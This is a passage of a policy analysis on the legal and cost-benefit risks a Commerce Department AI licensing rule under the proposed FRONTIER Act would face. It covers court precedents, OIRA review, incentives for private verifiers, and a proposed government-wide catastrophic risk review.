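Nobody can sue over a breach of Circular A-4, but a challenger to the rule can cite a breach as evidence. If Commerce discounted benefits at 3 percent and costs at 7 percent without giving a reason, a developer could cite the Circular as evidence of standard federal practice and argue that the unexplained departure from it was arbitrary. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit said that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on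 that analysis.

Agencies typically win about 70 percent of challenges to their rules. By one count, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent of its cases by July 2019, often because it had skipped steps or given poor reasons. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that courts have also repeatedly blocked proposals in the second term. An administration used to giving thin explanations could lose a case over an AI rule that a more careful one would win.

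The basic standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under Reagan, the federal highway safety agency had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that the benefits were uncertain because drivers might detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. The agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, and it couldn't justify the repeal merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain what the evidence showed and why it led to the decision.

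Commerce could meet this standard with expert forecasts, but it would have to connect them to particular requirements. A survey showing that experts fear an AI-assisted epidemic would be a reason to act, but not a reason to make verifiers report every three months instead of every six. Commerce would also have to discuss obvious alternatives, such as publication and incident reporting without licensed verifiers. *State Farm* would also make the rule harder to repeal, because a later administration would have to give equally good reasons for repealing it.

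Courts defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court said judges should defer most to an agency's predictive and scientific judgements. A court can also object when an agency assigns no value to an uncertain benefit. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit rejected fuel economy standards for which the government had assigned no value to lower carbon emissions. Estimates of that value varied widely, but the court said it was not zero. Commerce could use the same argument to defend a wide range of estimates for the risk from AI.

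In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required companies to include shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. The court found that the commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". Among other faults, the commission had relied on two studies that the court found unpersuasive and given too little weight to studies with contrary findings.

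Commerce would face the same temptation when choosing between the experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament and the superforecasters' much lower ones. If it used only the experts' figure, it would have to explain why. It would be safer to report both and show whether the rule passes under each. Commerce could also be accused of inconsistency if it took its costs from one baseline and its benefits from another.

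The *Business Roundtable* decision rested partly on statutes that require the SEC to consider efficiency and competition, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act directs Commerce to consider them in its regulations. The D.C. Circuit was also more lenient two years later in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*. The rule in that case made certain investment funds register and report data, partly to help regulators prevent another financial crisis. The CFTC couldn't say how much the data would reduce the risk, and the court answered that the law doesn't require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". A financial crisis is a fairly close comparison for an AI catastrophe, since both are rare and do great damage. But financial crises have happened many times, so a court might still ask Commerce for more evidence that the danger is real.

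In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA had been wrong to treat cost as irrelevant when deciding whether regulating mercury and similar pollutants from power plants was "appropriate and necessary", the test Congress had set. EPA had estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year, against benefits of $4 million to $6 million that it could price from reducing the targeted pollutants. Reductions in other pollutants were worth tens of billions more. The majority didn't require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect, so Commerce could compare costs with expert judgements about risk. But Commerce couldn't say that the danger of extinction makes costs irrelevant.

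The FRONTIER Act uses similar language for later changes. The House bill requires Commerce to issue the first framework regulations regardless of cost, but to update them as it finds "necessary or appropriate". A company could therefore use *Michigan* more easily against a stricter second version than against the first.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to an agency's findings of fact, so the ruling doesn't directly affect Commerce's forecasts, but it could affect what Commerce may forecast. The bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that this phrase excludes help that a rival's model already gives to anyone who asks.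 The bill separately excludes information that people can get from sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a rival's model doesn't count as publicly available. If a court sided with the developer, a model that merely matched its rivals might pose no catastrophic risk under the bill, and Commerce's probabilities would measure the wrong thing.

Commerce could also lose by failing to answer a comment adequately. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to cut ozone pollution that crosses state lines. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower courts had blocked the steps it depended on in 12 of them. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense for fewer states. EPA had said it could continue in the remaining states if a court removed some, but five justices thought EPA hadn't properly explained why the same requirements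 would still be justified there.

An AI rule would be especially exposed to this objection because the facts behind it could change during the comment period. A new open-weight model might match the closed ones, or a large developer might fall outside the rule. Commerce should publish the conditions under which each requirement would still be worthwhile, such as the minimum share of the risk that covered developers would have to account for. A court could also act quickly, as in *Ohio*, where the justices suspended the plan before any court had finally decided whether it was lawful.

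Developers would have some choice of where to challenge the regulations. The House bill sends lawsuits over emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington but doesn't name a court for lawsuits over the regulations, so a company could sue in a district it thought more sympathetic. Congress could prevent this by naming one court for both. Even if the agency lost, the rule might survive, since courts sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation.

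### When Congress has ordered the rule

Under the bill, Commerce "shall" issue the regulations, and the bill doesn't make that duty depend on their net benefits. If the analysis showed costs of $145 million a year and benefits of $50 million, Commerce would still have to issue them. It would report the result and choose the least wasteful version that satisfied the statute. OIRA could press for that version, but it couldn't lawfully insist that Commerce issue no rule.

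Some statutes go further and forbid the agency to weigh costs. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider the cost of meeting those standards when it sets them. EPA still estimates the costs for OIRA, but a company can't overturn a standard by showing that the costs exceed the benefits. A FRONTIER Act written this way might require developers to reduce catastrophic risk as far as is technically feasible. Errors in the cost-benefit analysis would then matter much less in court, but Commerce might have to require safeguards that cost far more than they were worth.

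A statutory deadline also limits OIRA's power to delay. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge held that OMB couldn't use its review to delay an EPA rule past a deadline set by Congress. If Commerce missed such a deadline, an advocacy group could probably get a court to order it to finish the rule, though the court couldn't order it to write a strong one. Lawsuits over agency inaction usually fail, and Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, calls the provision that allows them nearly a dead letter, but a missed deadline for a specific rule is the easiest kind of inaction to prove.

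### A cost-benefit test for every model

The bill applies a cost-benefit test to each model, though it doesn't require the regulations themselves to pass one. Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

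The hardest judgement in the analysis would therefore move from Commerce to private organisations, which would repeat it at least every six months. OIRA would review the licensing rule but none of these assessments, and the public would see only redacted reports. The verifier would also have to settle questions on which the bill gives little or no guidance.

The model in the earlier example of a three-month hold brings society about $16 billion a year in net value, or $4 billion if the verifier counts only its improvement over the next best models. If the danger is the AI-assisted epidemic used earlier, the loss is $835 billion counting only American deaths, or about $20 trillion counting deaths worldwide.

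| Benefits counted | Deaths counted | The model passes if the yearly chance of the epidemic is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | American | 1.9% |
| Improvement over other models | American | 0.48% |
| All | Worldwide | 0.08% |
| Improvement over other models | Worldwide | 0.02% |

A verifier could defend any of these readings, and the strictest is about 95 times as demanding as the loosest. Developers choose their verifiers, so they would have a reason to hire one that used the reading in the first row.

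The test is also less demanding than Circular A-4 in one respect. It compares all of a model's benefits with all of its remaining risk, without weighing the benefits of another safeguard against its cost. At a 1 percent yearly chance of the epidemic, the expected American loss is $8.35 billion, so the model passes on the first row. A $50 million safeguard that halved the chance would save about $4.2 billion a year, but the developer could meet the standard without it. The test could be too strict for a model with few benefits, which might fail even after its developer had taken every sensible precaution.

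Judging models one at a time could also let dangerous models pass. If ten models can each help an attacker equally, removing one barely changes the danger. Each verifier could therefore conclude that its client's model adds almost nothing to the risk, and all ten would pass.

Commerce could fix much of this in the licensing regulations, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for assessments. It could specify a value of a statistical life, say whose deaths count, and supply a common range of probabilities. It could also require verifiers to treat similar models as a group and to recommend any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost. This would put the main assumptions back through public comment and OIRA review. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and they could check whether an applicant's method was sound.

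The standard would help Commerce in one way in court, because Congress made clear that a small chance of an enormous loss matters when it told verifiers to consider probability and magnitude. A developer could hardly argue that Commerce should not have asked about unlikely disasters.

The standard would also expose Commerce to new legal challenges. Before licensing a verifier, Commerce must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. A developer or a rejected applicant could argue that no existing method can establish that. Commerce would have a better chance of winning if it read "ensure" as requiring a sound procedure for weighing evidence, because nobody can guarantee the result. Under *Loper Bright*, though, a judge would decide whether that reading was right.

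Developers might also object to private organisations exercising government power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. The example rule would probably survive for the same reason if Commerce decided when a correction became mandatory. It would be harder to defend if a verifier's recommendation bound the developer automatically. A right of appeal to Commerce would add little burden and remove most of that legal risk.

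### A review that OIRA would start itself

All of this assumes that an agency has proposed a rule. Livermore argues in the same paper, which the Institute for Law and AI published, that the larger failure is when an agency never proposes one. OIRA reviews what agencies send it and has little say in what they work on. Agencies have to defend a poor rule if they issue one, but they usually don't have to explain why they ignored a serious danger.

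Livermore thinks agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. Often no agency clearly has the job, and most of the people at risk can't vote because they are foreigners or not yet born. People also find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would look across the government for dangers that justify action on cost-benefit grounds. A president would start it by executive order. OIRA would coordinate an interagency group, take public comments and recommend rules, research or new laws. After clearing the backlog, the group would repeat the review periodically.

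There are two main precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular actions. One, which Livermore considers perhaps the most successful, urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats. Under President Obama, agencies had to review their existing rules and identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that neither effort had overwhelming results. Agencies may have put off better projects to respond, and they could dismiss a letter as one administrator's personal opinion.

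The most practical objection is that OIRA is already overstretched, so Livermore wants Congress to pay for extra staff. Another objection, prompted by the current administration, is that an OIRA committed to deregulation could use a new review mainly to look for AI rules to remove. One of Graham's letters asked agencies to reconsider several dozen existing rules. Livermore's insistence on net benefits, rather than a general principle of precaution, would offer some protection, but only if OIRA counted the benefits of preventing a catastrophe.

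Livermore also argues that the main barriers to using cost-benefit analysis on catastrophes are institutional rather than methodological. This convincingly explains why no agency started work on AI risk years ago, but it is less persuasive once Congress has ordered a rule, because Commerce would then have to compare safeguards whose effects nobody has measured. A government-wide review could help by funding those measurements before any agency needed them.

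If the FRONTIER Act passed, OIRA's review would be most useful for dangers the Act doesn't cover. Commerce couldn't lower the computing threshold or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, even if the benefits of either step clearly exceeded its costs. OIRA could compare such measures with the regulations Commerce was writing and report the better ones to Congress.
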